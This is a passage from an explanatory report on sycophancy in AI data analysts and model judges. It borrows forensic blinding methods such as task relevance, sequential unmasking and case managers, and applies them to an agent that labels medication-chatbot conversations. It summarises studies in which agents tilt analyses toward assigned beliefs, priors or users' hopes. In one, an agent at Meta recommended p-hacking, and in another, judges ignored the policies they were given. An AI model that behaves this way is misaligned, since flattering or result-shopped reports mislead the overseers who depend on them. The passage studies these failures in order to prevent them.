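If the model initially gives X a 50% chance and considers the evidence 80% likely if X is true and 40% likely if X is false, it should raise its estimate to 67%. Suppose it says only 55%, and the user's opinion then pushes it to 65%, improving the answer for a bad reason. In the experiments, such pushes usually reduced the error of models that had moved too little and increased the error of those that had moved too far. This is mostly arithmetic, because the comparison covers cases in which the opinion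 raised the estimate, and raising an estimate that is already too high can only make it worse. The result still shows why accuracy is a poor test of deference.

An agent asked to read evidence should be held to a stricter standard than *BASIL*'s, one that treats any shift toward the overseer's expectation as a problem, including the part that would be reasonable in conversation. The team's confidence may be good evidence that the fix works in general, but it has no bearing on whether the chatbot gave an unsafe dose in a conversation the agent can read for itself. It is task-irrelevant information, like a confession in a fingerprint comparison. If the agent lets that confidence affect its count, the team will count its own opinion twice.

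### Three influences that produce the same shift

Experiments on AI analysts often appear together as evidence of sycophancy, although many of them don't involve an overseer's opinion at all. A conclusion can follow an expectation from three different places:

| Influence | How a test would vary it in the medication example | Whose expectation the conclusion follows |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to the overseer | The request mentions that the team hopes the fix worked | The team's |
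| Assigned belief | The instructions tell the agent to act as an analyst who thinks such fixes usually work | The role's |
| The model's own prior, meaning how likely it considers a claim before seeing the evidence | Nobody states a belief, but one version calls the product a medical chatbot and another calls it "system X" | The model's, from its training |

The three call for different remedies. Deleting the team's hopes from the request addresses the first and rewriting the role addresses the second, but neither addresses the third. Bhalla and Gligorić, Atwell and colleagues, and Ben Natan and Tsur all test deference, mostly with short questions, while the larger studies of data analysis mostly test something else.

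### Analysts with an assigned belief

Miao and colleagues tested the effect of assigning beliefs to AI agents. Besides immigration and welfare, they chose three questions on which human researchers disagree: whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each of the four questions, they wrote two roles with opposing beliefs and ran 20 agents in each, for a total of 160 final analyses. Agents in both roles had the same data, model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and number of attempts, and no prompt asked for a particular result.

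The two sides reached different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the researchers could compare the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey data and whose views on immigration were on record. Each analysis estimated the change in support for welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The human teams on opposite sides differed by 2.8 points on average and the agents by 2.0, or 72% of the human gap.

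Because the agents logged every attempt, the researchers could see when the gap appeared. In the first of the ten rounds, the opposed agents got almost the same results, so an evaluator who checked only that round would have missed the gap. It then widened as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. For example, agents with the pro-immigration role were more likely than their opponents to measure immigration by flows rather than by the number of immigrants already in the country, and flows tended to give more positive estimates. The gap widened again at the end, when each agent picked one of its hundred analyses to report.

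The researchers also scrambled the immigration figures across countries and years, which removed any real relationship with attitudes to welfare. The opposed agents still differed by 0.8 points, 40% of the gap on the real data, and that difference could come only from the choices the agents made.

A separate AI reviewer, built on another company's model, passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%), and passed the two sides at similar rates. All the gaps above come from analyses that passed. Like the study's human reviewers, the AI reviewer saw only the finished analysis, not the other 99. (The researchers' proposed remedy, the m-value, measures how extreme a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run.)

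The prompts did more than assign a belief. They told the agent to approach the analysis from its perspective and to trust its own judgment about which findings were credible, and they told it to recall that perspective at the start of every round. An agent that follows such a role is partly doing as it was told, and the repeated reminders may have helped widen the gap. The experiment shows how far an agent can move a result without making a detectable error, but not that an agent would go as far to please a team hoping for a particular result.

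A similar experiment found almost no effect. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to two newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, and ran each 20 times per prompt. One prompt told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates moved only very slightly, and against the assigned belief. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in five runs rather than two, and Codex in four rather than three. With so few runs, chance could easily explain both changes, but a modest real effect could also go undetected.

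Differences in design could explain the disagreement. Miao and colleagues compared two opposed beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, which should give a smaller gap. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged every estimate that an agent produced, so an agent that picked out one favourable result at the end would barely have affected the average. They also didn't remind agents of their belief before each round. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time.

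*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), the largest study of this kind, ran 4,946 analyses with four models and three datasets, including a well-known one on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. It used five framings: one was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible, one called it plausible, and two asked the agent to look for support. The stronger of these two requests openly encouraged the agent to try analyses until one worked. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. Between the "implausible" framing and the strongest request for support, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

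### When the overseer asks for the answer

The last two framings come closer to deference, in an extreme form, because someone asks for the result they want and the agent doesn't have to guess what would please them. An auditing model read the full log of each run and rejected 53% to 57% of the runs in which the agent was asked to look for support, compared with 23% of the neutral ones. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts, so it sometimes audited its own model's work.

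A request for support can also change an agent's conclusion without changing its estimates. In another prompt, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The estimates stayed much the same. For Claude Code, the share that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from 19% to 26%, a difference within the range of chance, but the number of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. For Codex, that number rose only from 3 to 5.

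The researchers attribute the change in Claude Code mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and statistically significant. Under the biased prompt, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule declared support. But if 18 of the 20 runs declared support, at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have done so. A rule evidently gave little protection when the same agent wrote and applied it.

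The team in the medication example should therefore compare the written verdicts as well as the counts. An agent could flag 48 conversations under every brief and still call the fix "largely successful" in one report and "inadequate" in another. A counterfactual test that recorded only the count would find no bias, even though a manager who read only the summary would get a different verdict depending on the brief.

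Evidence from everyday work is scarcer, but it concerns real overseers with real preferences. Engineers at Meta built an agent to help colleagues with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product by showing them to randomly chosen users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a number of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one looks statistically significant. For example, it suggested dropping the days with unfavourable results. One user had asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant result, and another wanted a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date.

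The agent at Meta only chooses which procedures to run, and fixed, tested code produces every figure in its reports' tables and charts. This prevents invented numbers, but a correct calculation on a convenient set of days is still misleading. The engineers now audit finished sessions for searches of this kind. Their report gives no rate and doesn't compare matched requests, so it can't show how often the agent would have proposed the same exclusions to someone with no stake in the result. It does show that such deference happens outside experiments. *Intelligence Without Integrity* supplies some of the controlled evidence that Meta's report lacks, finding that estimates moved toward the result the user seemed to want.

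### The model's own prior

A conclusion can follow an expectation even when no person has expressed one. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Eddie Yang tested this in 1,800 runs, giving the agents neither a role nor a hint of the desired answer. To measure what each of four agents already considered likely, the experiment first had it choose between pairs of claims 162 times per topic. All four rated alcohol a more likely cause of throat cancer than COVID-19 vaccination. The agents then analysed invented health records that were identical except for the name of the exposure, which was alcohol, vaccination or "exposure X".

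In the first set of records, the exposure caused cancer. Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that it was harmful 84 percentage points more often when it was labeled alcohol than when it was labeled vaccination. The gap was 70 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 88 for GLM-5.2, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave about the same answer whatever the label. The agents showed a weaker version of this pattern when they looked for election fraud or forecast the outcome of a war.

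Someone who knows the research on vaccines has good reason to distrust one surprising dataset, so using prior knowledge isn't a fault in itself. Yang therefore looked for signs that agents were choosing their methods to suit the conclusion. The records included visits and prescriptions from after the exposure, which a correct analysis would leave out. Including them hid the real harm in the first set and created a false appearance of harm in a second set that had none.

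An agent with honest but mistaken ideas about how vaccines or alcohol work should make the same choice in both sets, but GLM-5.2 didn't. It preferred the wrong method in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs when that method hid a real harm, but in none of the vaccine runs and 20% of the alcohol runs when it created a false harm. Gemini's choices reversed in the same way, though the differences were smaller. Claude used the wrong method in 66% of the vaccine runs in the first set and never in the second, under either name, so its choices only partly fit the explanation.

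GPT-5.6 Sol was the steadiest agent, but when the exposure did no harm, it still concluded that the exposure was harmful in 26% of vaccine runs, 40% of "exposure X" runs and 32% of alcohol runs. Claude was wrong less often under all three names, even though in the first set its answers had depended far more on the name.

Comparing counterfactual briefs that differ only in the overseer's hopes won't reveal this kind of prior. If the agent already assumes that fixes of this sort tend to work, the assumption affects its conclusions under the hopeful, neutral and pessimistic briefs alike. The team would need a different counterfactual pair to detect it, for example one in which the agent doesn't know which conversations came after the fix.

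Giving the model less discretion also helped. GLM-5.2's gap between alcohol and vaccination fell from 88 points to 72 when the task stated exactly which effect to estimate, and to 54 when the description of the data also made clear which measurements came after the exposure. The team could similarly decide, before any agent reads the conversations, whether a partial or hedged answer about a dose counts as a failure.

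## Deciding what the examiner or the model needs to know

Some sentences in the team's request should change the agent's labels. For example, the agent can't do the work without a definition of an unsafe dose, and that definition would change many of the labels. So the team has to decide what the task requires before hiding anything from the agent.

### The test of task relevance

In 2015 the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US Department of Justice, recommended that examiners rely only on task-relevant information. It defined this as information a competent examiner needs to answer a given question by correctly applying an accepted method to the physical evidence submitted.

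*More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015), a post on a blog about forensic science and the law, connects the test to the statistical idea of conditional independence. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "one finger left both prints", E what the examiner sees in the prints, and C a piece of context. The context is irrelevant if, under each hypothesis the examiner is considering,

P(E given H and C) = P(E given H)

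A confession satisfies this equation because it doesn't affect how alike two prints from the same finger look. If the print came from a curved bottle, the examiner needs to know that, because a curved surface makes some distortions more likely and so the equation doesn't hold.

The same post raises the objection that perhaps examiners should accept biasing information if it makes them more accurate, just as statisticians often accept a biased estimator because its estimates tend to be closer to the truth.

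*Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls this a persistent counterargument and answers it with Thompson's modelling, which found that lowering the threshold for a match can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. A jury may give the weakened match its usual weight and also hear about the confession. This reply depends on someone later combining the examiner's conclusion with other evidence. A detective who wanted only a best guess about one print, and had nothing else to combine it with, might do better with an examiner who knew everything about the case.

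The objection applies to the agent too. If the fix works, a conversation from after the fix is less likely to be a failure, so an agent that knew the dates might label borderline cases slightly more accurately. But if the agent assumes the fix works when it labels conversations, we can't use its labels to test whether the fix works.

### Information that is both needed and biasing

The Commission's test excludes the confession but not the suspect's fingerprint, which the examiner needs but which can also bias the result. In the Madrid bombing case, a database search had picked out the prints of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, as similar to the one from the scene. FBI examiners studied his prints alongside the print from the scene without first evaluating each on its own (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022, *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*). The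 Justice Department's inspector general concluded that this had probably encouraged circular reasoning. The examiners also knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list. A laboratory could have withheld that information entirely, but it could only have delayed showing them his prints.

In 2021 Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka proposed a way to handle such material, called Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded (LSU-E). Sequential unmasking means having the examiner record a judgment of the evidence before seeing further information, step by step. The original version covered comparisons of patterns such as fingerprints, and the expanded one is meant for any forensic decision. It rates each piece of information on three properties:

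- Biasing power is how strongly the information pushes the examiner toward a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who is interpreting it.
- Relevance is how essential it is to the task.

*Operation makalu air crash* gives examples from identifying bodies by their teeth. The question "did the deceased have his upper right tooth extracted?", put to a family, has high biasing power because it suggests its own answer. A photograph of the teeth is more objective than a dentist's chart, and records of fillings and crowns are more relevant than a history of gum disease.

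Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the three properties into a worksheet, mainly for the staff who receive a case before the examiner does. The user records a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each property, explains the ratings and describes how to limit any harm. Lower ratings are better, so the user rates subjectivity and irrelevance instead of objectivity and relevance.

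Another examiner's decision about the same material, for example, has a suggested rating of 4 for biasing power, because such decisions have influenced the next examiner in experiments. The suggested rating for subjectivity is 3, because the meaning of the decision depends partly on the quality of the evidence and on what the second examiner thinks of the first. The suggested rating for irrelevance is 5, because the second examiner is supposed to give an independent opinion. The worksheet's remedy is a second examination by someone who doesn't know the first result.

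The ratings are informed judgments, not measurements. The worksheet rates a confession 5 for biasing power and an alibi 4, but in Dror and Charlton's small experiment alibis changed four decisions and confessions none. Adding the three ratings together would also be a mistake. The ranked list of candidates from a fingerprint database gets 4, 4 and 3, a total of 11, while knowing which side hired the examiner gets 4, 1 and 5, a total of 10. Yet the examiner probably needs the list at some stage and never needs to know who did the hiring. It would be more sensible to use the irrelevance rating to decide whether the examiner should see something at all, and the other two to decide when. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that laboratories could set a cut-off above which an examiner never sees the information, but they don't specify what it should be.

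### Sorting the information in the medication example

The table applies this approach to the agent that labels the 400 conversations. Each set of ratings comes from the closest forensic item and lists biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance, in that order. The worksheet has no counterpart for the policy text, so the ratings for that text are a guess.

| Information | Closest forensic item | Ratings | When to give it | Reason |
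|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversations | Sample from the crime scene | 1, 3, 1 | Now | They are the evidence. |
| The policy text | None | 1, 2, 1 | Now | It defines an unsafe dose and settles whether a hedged answer counts as a failure. |
| A pharmacist's model reply to each question (the expected answer) | Suspect's sample | 4, 4, 1 | Later | It can help with doubtful labels, but an agent that sees it first may mark any different reply as a failure. |
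| Last month's failure rate | Results of similar past cases | 4, 3, 3 | Later | It helps to interpret the total but not to read a conversation. |
| The team's hopes | Suggestion of what the conclusion should be | 4, 4, 5 | Never | They say nothing about what the chatbot wrote. |
| The launch date | Knowing that a person's case depends on the result | 5, 1, 5 | Never | It reveals how much the team needs good news. |
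| The chatbot's name and version | Background of the suspect | 4, 4, 5 | Never | An unsafe dose is unsafe whichever version suggested it. |
| Earlier verdicts on the same conversations | Another examiner's decision | 4, 3, 5 | Never | Someone else can compare the two sets of labels afterwards. |

Withholding the version changes the agent's job. Its original task included reporting whether the fix had worked, so it needed to know which conversations came after the fix. But a short script can sort the finished labels into "before" and "after" and calculate both rates. The agent then doesn't need to see the version, and it can't write a flattering verdict on the fix.

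These "never" entries apply only to the agent. The team leader needs the launch date to plan the release, and may reasonably want to see last month's failure rate alongside the new one.

None of the borrowed ratings comes from experiments on models, but the team can measure each item's biasing power by giving the model two prompts that differ only in that item. If the launch date doesn't change any labels, hiding it matters less.

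### When a judge sees too little

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that showing a model judge as little as possible out of caution, perhaps only the agent's report, can be worse than having no judge. They had the same judges assess the same texts with and without the material each text had to respect, such as its source document.

In one case, a system retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that they didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged that one gave a price range per square foot.

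Three judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had already checked. They scored 57% to 59% without the source document and 78% to 80% with it, where guessing would score 50%. Without the document, the most expensive judge did hardly any better than the cheapest, though it cost 10 to 17 times as much.

The harm grew when a system acted on the judge's complaints. Two models had written 1,080 answers to requests with constraints that a program could check, on length or format for example. Each model then revised its own answers once:

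| Feedback before the revision | Constraints met afterwards |
|---|---|
| No revision | 84% |
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| An instruction to revise, with no complaints | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge that saw the answer and the request | 88% |
| A program's list of the constraints that had failed | 90% |

The uninformed judge's complaints led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller test with three rounds of revision, the uninformed judge made the answers worse each time.

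Few real judges would see neither the request nor the constraints, so Kumar and colleagues also tried a judge that saw the user's request with the constraints removed, as if the developer had put them in separate instructions. Its complaints lowered the share of constraints met by 8 percentage points, while a plain instruction to revise raised it by about 6. On factual questions, a judge without the source did about as much damage as a plain instruction to revise, and on arithmetic the damage it did could have been due to chance. The evidence that an uninformed judge is worse than no judge therefore comes mainly from tasks with explicit requirements.

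These results don't support showing a judge everything. When given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, the judge found 98% of the errors it found with the whole source and raised slightly more false alarms. Giving it a source from a different question increased false alarms by 69%.

A reference answer also lowered judges' scores in some cases. Judges of news summaries scored 77% with the original article, but 62% when they also saw a correct summary written by a person. Kumar and colleagues think the judges marked sentences as errors if the human summary didn't contain them, although many summaries can be faithful to one article. On questions with a single right answer, adding the reference improved the score. In the medication example, the policy should therefore include the maximum safe dose of each drug from the start, but a pharmacist's sample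 reply should come later because it is only one of many acceptable replies.

A judge that checks the agent's labels needs the policy and the conversations, though perhaps only the exchanges that bear on a dose. But a judge given the policy may not apply it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe under different policies. One policy treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral questions about sensitive subjects as unsafe. On a set of requests in four languages, the changes in policy should have altered more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges altered only about 5%. They were also about as accurate with no policy as with the ordinary one, which suggests that they were mostly applying a standard learned in training.

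Background information helped when the judges knew little about the subject. Explaining recent slang and events improved their scores by about 10% on requests that used them. Explaining regional terms brought no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges already knew them. Explaining unrelated terms did little harm, but those explanations gave no hint of the verdict anyone wanted, so this result doesn't show whether telling the judges what the team hopes for would do harm.

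The medication team can check for the same problem by running its judge under two versions of the policy, one that counts hedged answers as failures and one that doesn't. Verdicts on the borderline cases should shift substantially. If they barely change, the judge isn't using the policy. Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2", while keeping the definitions, made the judges more than twice as responsive to changed policies, apparently because the original labels had been cueing the old standard.

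### Why pathologists want the whole story

Forensic pathologists have long made a similar argument against withholding information. They determine the cause of a death and its manner, which is usually classified in the United States as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. Some argue that their work is a branch of medicine, not a mechanical test, and that working without a patient's history is more dangerous than working with it.

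A case in the National Academies' *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* (2025) supports them. A 24-year-old man died in a tribal prison in Montana, and the autopsy found no obvious injury or disease. Under the microscope, the pathologist, Deland Weyrauch, saw signs in the kidneys that muscle tissue had broken down, which can stop the heart. Such a breakdown has many possible causes, including drugs and physical restraint. Weyrauch found two psychiatric drugs in the man's system, and the prison's video showed the man sitting calmly in a restraint chair, which made restraint an unlikely cause. Weyrauch then learned from the ambulance report that the man had said he had taken four bottles of the drugs in a first attempt at suicide. He ruled the death a suicide.

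The statement to the ambulance crew resembles a confession, which a fingerprint examiner should never hear. But Weyrauch had to decide what the man had intended, and couldn't determine that from the body. Whether information is relevant depends on the question, so a list drawn up for fingerprints can't simply be reused for deaths.

Withholding information from an examiner to prevent bias can go wrong, as the autopsy of George Floyd shows. Floyd died in 2020 after a police officer knelt on his neck, and the pathologist chose not to watch the videos of the arrest before the autopsy because he didn't want to bias his examination. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, object that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are the starting point of the investigation and that no one should hide them at any stage. They suggest it would have been better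 to withhold Floyd's race. They also propose a counterfactual check, in which the pathologist imagines the same events with different people and asks whether the ruling would change. In their example, a large Black man kneels on the neck of a handcuffed white woman until she stops moving. If a pathologist would call her death a homicide but not Floyd's, something other than the medical facts is affecting the ruling.

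In *Cognitive bias*, a set of slides for the National Academies, Dror also describes the decision about the videos as a misuse of LSU-E. He and Kukucka had written that the video might guide an autopsy more than bias it. Dror accepts that pathologists need context, but he wants them to decide which kinds they need, justify the choice and record what they were told. Some items are hard to classify, such as who brought an injured child to the hospital or which neighbourhood the child came from. Dror, Melinek and colleagues (2021) say in *Authors' Response to Peterson et al Commentary on* that their research called for exactly this discussion.

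Both sides therefore agree that a pathologist needs some context, and disagree mainly about whether the profession should limit it or let each pathologist decide. Letting individuals decide is risky if people rarely notice their own bias, but strict limits could have prevented Weyrauch from seeing the ambulance report. The National Academies call for both full information and a culture that reduces bias. They also note that nobody knows how accurate rulings on cause and manner of death are, so neither side can yet show that its approach produces fewer errors.

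An agent that labels conversations is much like a fingerprint examiner, since nearly everything it needs is in the conversations and the policy. An agent asked why the chatbot still gives unsafe doses is closer to Weyrauch, and may need the version history, the details of the fix and last month's results. The team could give the two jobs to separate agents, so that the one with this background information never labels the conversations.

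## Withholding the expectation from the model and from the judge

Separating the two jobs helps only if the agent that labels the conversations never learns what the team hopes to find. The team leader can't easily ensure this, because people who want a particular answer can unintentionally reveal it in a request. Detectives can do the same when they send evidence to a crime laboratory, so some laboratories put someone between the detective and the examiner.

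### The case manager

In *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, Thompson (2011) describes two extremes. In the first, which he names after the television series *CSI*, forensic scientists work alongside detectives, sometimes join interrogations, and then run the tests themselves. They know which questions matter, but also which results would help the detectives' case. At the other extreme, examiners receive samples and a list of tests but almost no information about the case, so they are hard to bias but may run useless tests.

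The case manager model splits the work between two people. The case manager talks to the detectives, helps decide what to collect and which tests to run, and knows the whole case. The examiner runs the tests and learns from the manager only the facts relevant to them, such as the kind of surface a fingerprint came from. The examiner then writes a report, which the manager takes to the detectives and helps them interpret.

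Thompson collects DNA analysts' notes that show what can happen without this separation. An analyst in Virginia recorded that the suspect might have committed other rapes and added, "Need this case to put S. away." An analyst in California wrote that the prosecutor wanted DNA to connect "this guy" to the scene.

An existing employee can serve as the manager. According to slides from NIST, the US standards institute, the role can be permanent or rotate among the staff, and the Victoria Police in Australia and the Netherlands Forensic Institute both have such a manager. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a narrower version that the Dutch police use for fingerprint searches. Only the examiner who assesses a mark and decides how thoroughly to search for it knows about the case. After that, the search system displays little more than a case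 number, a code for the mark and the unit that entered it. Examiners also don't work on marks from their own region, presumably because they may have heard about the crime.

Laboratories disagree about whether these procedures are practical. In interviews with 56 managers from 11 agencies, reported in *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018), some managers dismissed procedures as impractical that other laboratories were already using. In some disciplines the work even went faster, because examiners no longer read irrelevant details. But a survey of American laboratory directors, which 174 of 488 answered, found that most laboratories had not yet introduced such procedures. These managers' accounts of what is workable don't show whether examiners made fewer mistakes.

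The same project did test how context affects bloodstain analysts, by having 46 of them interpret stains that researchers had made by known methods. Other scientific findings and information from the investigation influenced their interpretations, but a colleague's reported opinion did not. A case manager with limited time might therefore start by screening the investigation file.

Withholding case information from examiners takes staff, and old paperwork and software make it harder. Kunkler and Roy (2023), in *Reducing the impact of cognitive bias in decision making*, note that a laboratory may need considerable resources, and that individual examiners can't easily set up the system without their managers. The crime laboratory in Houston created a case management division in 2015. Its toxicologists, who had been able to read the entire police file, then received barcoded blood tubes and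 the type of offence, which they needed because a death required extra tests. Other examiners there could still see suspects' names and officers' comments, because commercial laboratory software couldn't hide individual fields. Officers also wrote details on the packaging, and repackaging everything would have cost too much. Researchers at CSAFE want to count how many details of the offence end up on request forms, so that laboratories know what to remove.

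### A case manager for a language model

A team that uses a language model can set up the same separation much more cheaply. For the 400 conversations, it could work like this:

1. The team leader writes the full request, including the hopes and the launch date, and sends it only to the case manager. This can be a person, a script or a separate model.
2. The case manager builds a new brief from the list of permitted items. It contains the policy, the conversations in random order under random codes, and the question "Which of these conversations break the policy?"
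3. A fresh instance of the model, meaning a new session with no shared history or files, labels the conversations.
4. If the instance needs something clarified, it asks the case manager and not the team.
5. A script matches the codes to the versions of the chatbot and calculates the two failure rates.
6. The team stores the original request, the stripped brief, any clarifications and the labels together.

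In the second step, copying in what the agent may see is safer than deleting what it may not. Anything the case manager overlooks while deleting reaches the agent, but if it overlooks something while copying, the agent can ask for the missing information.

The case manager has been told what the team wants, so it shouldn't also choose the evidence. If it picked 100 of the 400 conversations as "representative", its selection could favour the fix even though the agent reading them is blinded. It should pass all 400 to the agent or let a script draw a random sample.

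With the stored brief, a reviewer can read exactly what the agent received, provided that the record includes any standing instructions and anything the agent's tools returned. Laboratories rarely have such a record, and nobody can reconstruct everything a detective mentioned on the phone.

A new session can still contain information about the user, because some assistants store a profile of the user and load it before the first question. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) treats such a profile as a possible cause of sycophancy even when there has been no conversation. Its experiment compares a model's answers to the same question asked alone, after a paragraph about the user, and after a paragraph about somebody else. The medication team should run its agent from an account with no profile or memory, since a profile of the team leader might well mention the month spent on the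 fix.

### Sixty disputes with the sides swapped

A simpler approach would be to give the agent the whole request and tell it to ignore the team's hopes. Christian and Mazor tested this kind of instruction on two models, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates disagreeing over washing up or neighbours disagreeing over an overhanging tree. Each prompt gave both people's full accounts, one labelled as the user's side and the other as "their" side. The model had to say in one word whether it sided with the user or the other person.

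The researchers then swapped the labels, so the person who had been the user became the other party. They also swapped the order of the accounts, which made four versions of each dispute and 240 prompts in total. The accounts themselves never changed, so a model that judged only their content would have supported the same person every time.

They measured the effect in logits, which here are the same log odds that *BASIL* used. If A and B are the two people in a dispute,

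shift = ln[P(A)/P(B)] when A is the user − ln[P(A)/P(B)] when B is the user

where P(A) is the probability that the model sides with A. The average shift was 9.34 logits for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen. Suppose A and B have equally good cases. With a shift of 9.34, the model would side with A about 99% of the time when A is the user and about 1% of the time when B is. With a shift of 16.10, the two figures would be 99.97% and 0.03%.

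These averages don't show how many verdicts changed. A model that goes from 99% to 99.99% sure has moved by 4.6 logits without changing its answer. The averages also don't show that GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, whereas Qwen leaned toward the user in all 60.

Christian and Mazor tried telling the model not to be sycophantic or biased toward the user, to ignore the fact that one party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know which party was the user. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 logits with each of the three instructions. The last two reduced GPT-4.1's shift but left between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, and even 2.5 would move an evenly balanced dispute from about 22% to 78%.

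The instruction not to be sycophantic made GPT-4.1 overcorrect. Its shift became −5.94 logits, so in an evenly balanced dispute it would have sided with the other person about 95% of the time. An agent that overcorrected for the team's hopes in this way might label harmless conversations as failures, and the team could not tell from the labels alone.

### Redacting within the same conversation

Another shortcut is to show the model a clean version of the request after it has read the full one. Christian and Mazor tried this only in a separate experiment, in which they varied a person's race and gender across 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They measured how far each answer was from the one the same model gave when the description mentioned neither.

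| What the model received | Qwen: average distance from its blinded answer (logits) | GPT-4.1: average distance from its blinded answer (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| The full description | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A question about what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted description later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

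In the last row, the conversation already contained a correctly redacted description, and the user asked the model to imagine that it had never seen the original. Neither model then showed a detectable preference for any race or gender, but their individual answers were further from the blinded answers than when nobody mentioned bias. Someone who compared only the average treatment of each group would have concluded that the redaction worked.

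Some of the added distance has little to do with race or gender, because several of the instructions made the models more likely to answer "yes" in general. That moves every answer away from the blinded one, which is still a poor result for anyone who wants to know how the model would have answered without the information.

### Asking a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool for sending questions to a fresh copy of itself. In the experiment on race and gender, the models sometimes used it sensibly. Qwen called the copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24% when told to ignore those details. They almost never called it when told not to discriminate, although that instruction had much the same aim.

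In the disputes, Qwen hardly ever used the tool. GPT-4.1 used it in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, most often when it had no instruction about bias. The questions often left out information that the copy needed. The researchers therefore wrote the blinded questions themselves, replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". They then showed the copy's answer to the model that knew who the user was.

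This reduced sycophancy more than any of the instructions, but some remained because the models followed the copy more often when its answer favoured the user. GPT-4.1 followed it 83% of the time when the answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. For each model, the difference was small enough to be chance under one of the three instructions. Christian and Mazor take the pattern as a sign that the favouritism was partly knowing, which would make it a matter of incentive as well as information.

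Qwen's overall rate of following the copy, 85%, can't be right as reported. An overall rate has to lie between the rates for the two groups that make it up, and 85% is lower than both. GPT-4.1's overall rate, 79%, does lie between its two group rates. The 85% may include runs without any instruction, in which both models followed the copy less often, or it may be a mistake. The difference between 94% and 89% doesn't depend on the 85% figure.

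The lesson for the medication team is to use the blinded labels as they are. An agent that knows about the Friday release can accept the welcome ones and reconsider the others if it gets the labels back. Thompson's case manager could do something similar when explaining an examiner's report to a detective, which is one reason to have the examiner write down the result first.

Each extra call made for blinding costs money and makes the user wait. This matters more in a chat than in the labelling job, where a blinded agent can replace the informed one.

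### Are instructions enough for newer models?

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are old models, and both had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. Newer evidence is more favorable to instructions. Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. They too found that telling a model not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and could backfire. But when they had the model think through what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, sycophancy fell to almost nothing, and the model still responded to real evidence.

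That result conflicts with the failure of the instruction to "answer as if you didn't know". The difference might come from better models, the room to reason, or the prompt, which asks the model to consider a specific alternative instead of imagining that it lacks the information.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives a reason to prefer withholding the expectation even if instructions keep improving. It presents deference to the user as one case of models' general tendency to revise their answers as new information enters the conversation. When a user's belief conflicted with a claim from a source that seemed reliable, models sided with the source more often than with the user. They also kept using information in the conversation when they were no longer acting as the user's assistant. A judge or labelling agent could therefore be swayed by a stated expectation even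 though it has no user to please.

If this account is right, making a model less sycophantic may also make it less responsive to information it should use, such as the team's policy on hedged answers. Withholding the expectation avoids that trade-off because the agent can take everything in the brief seriously. A team that still prefers an instruction can test it by running both the full request with the instruction and the stripped brief without it, then comparing the labels one by one.

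### What the judge knows about the stakes

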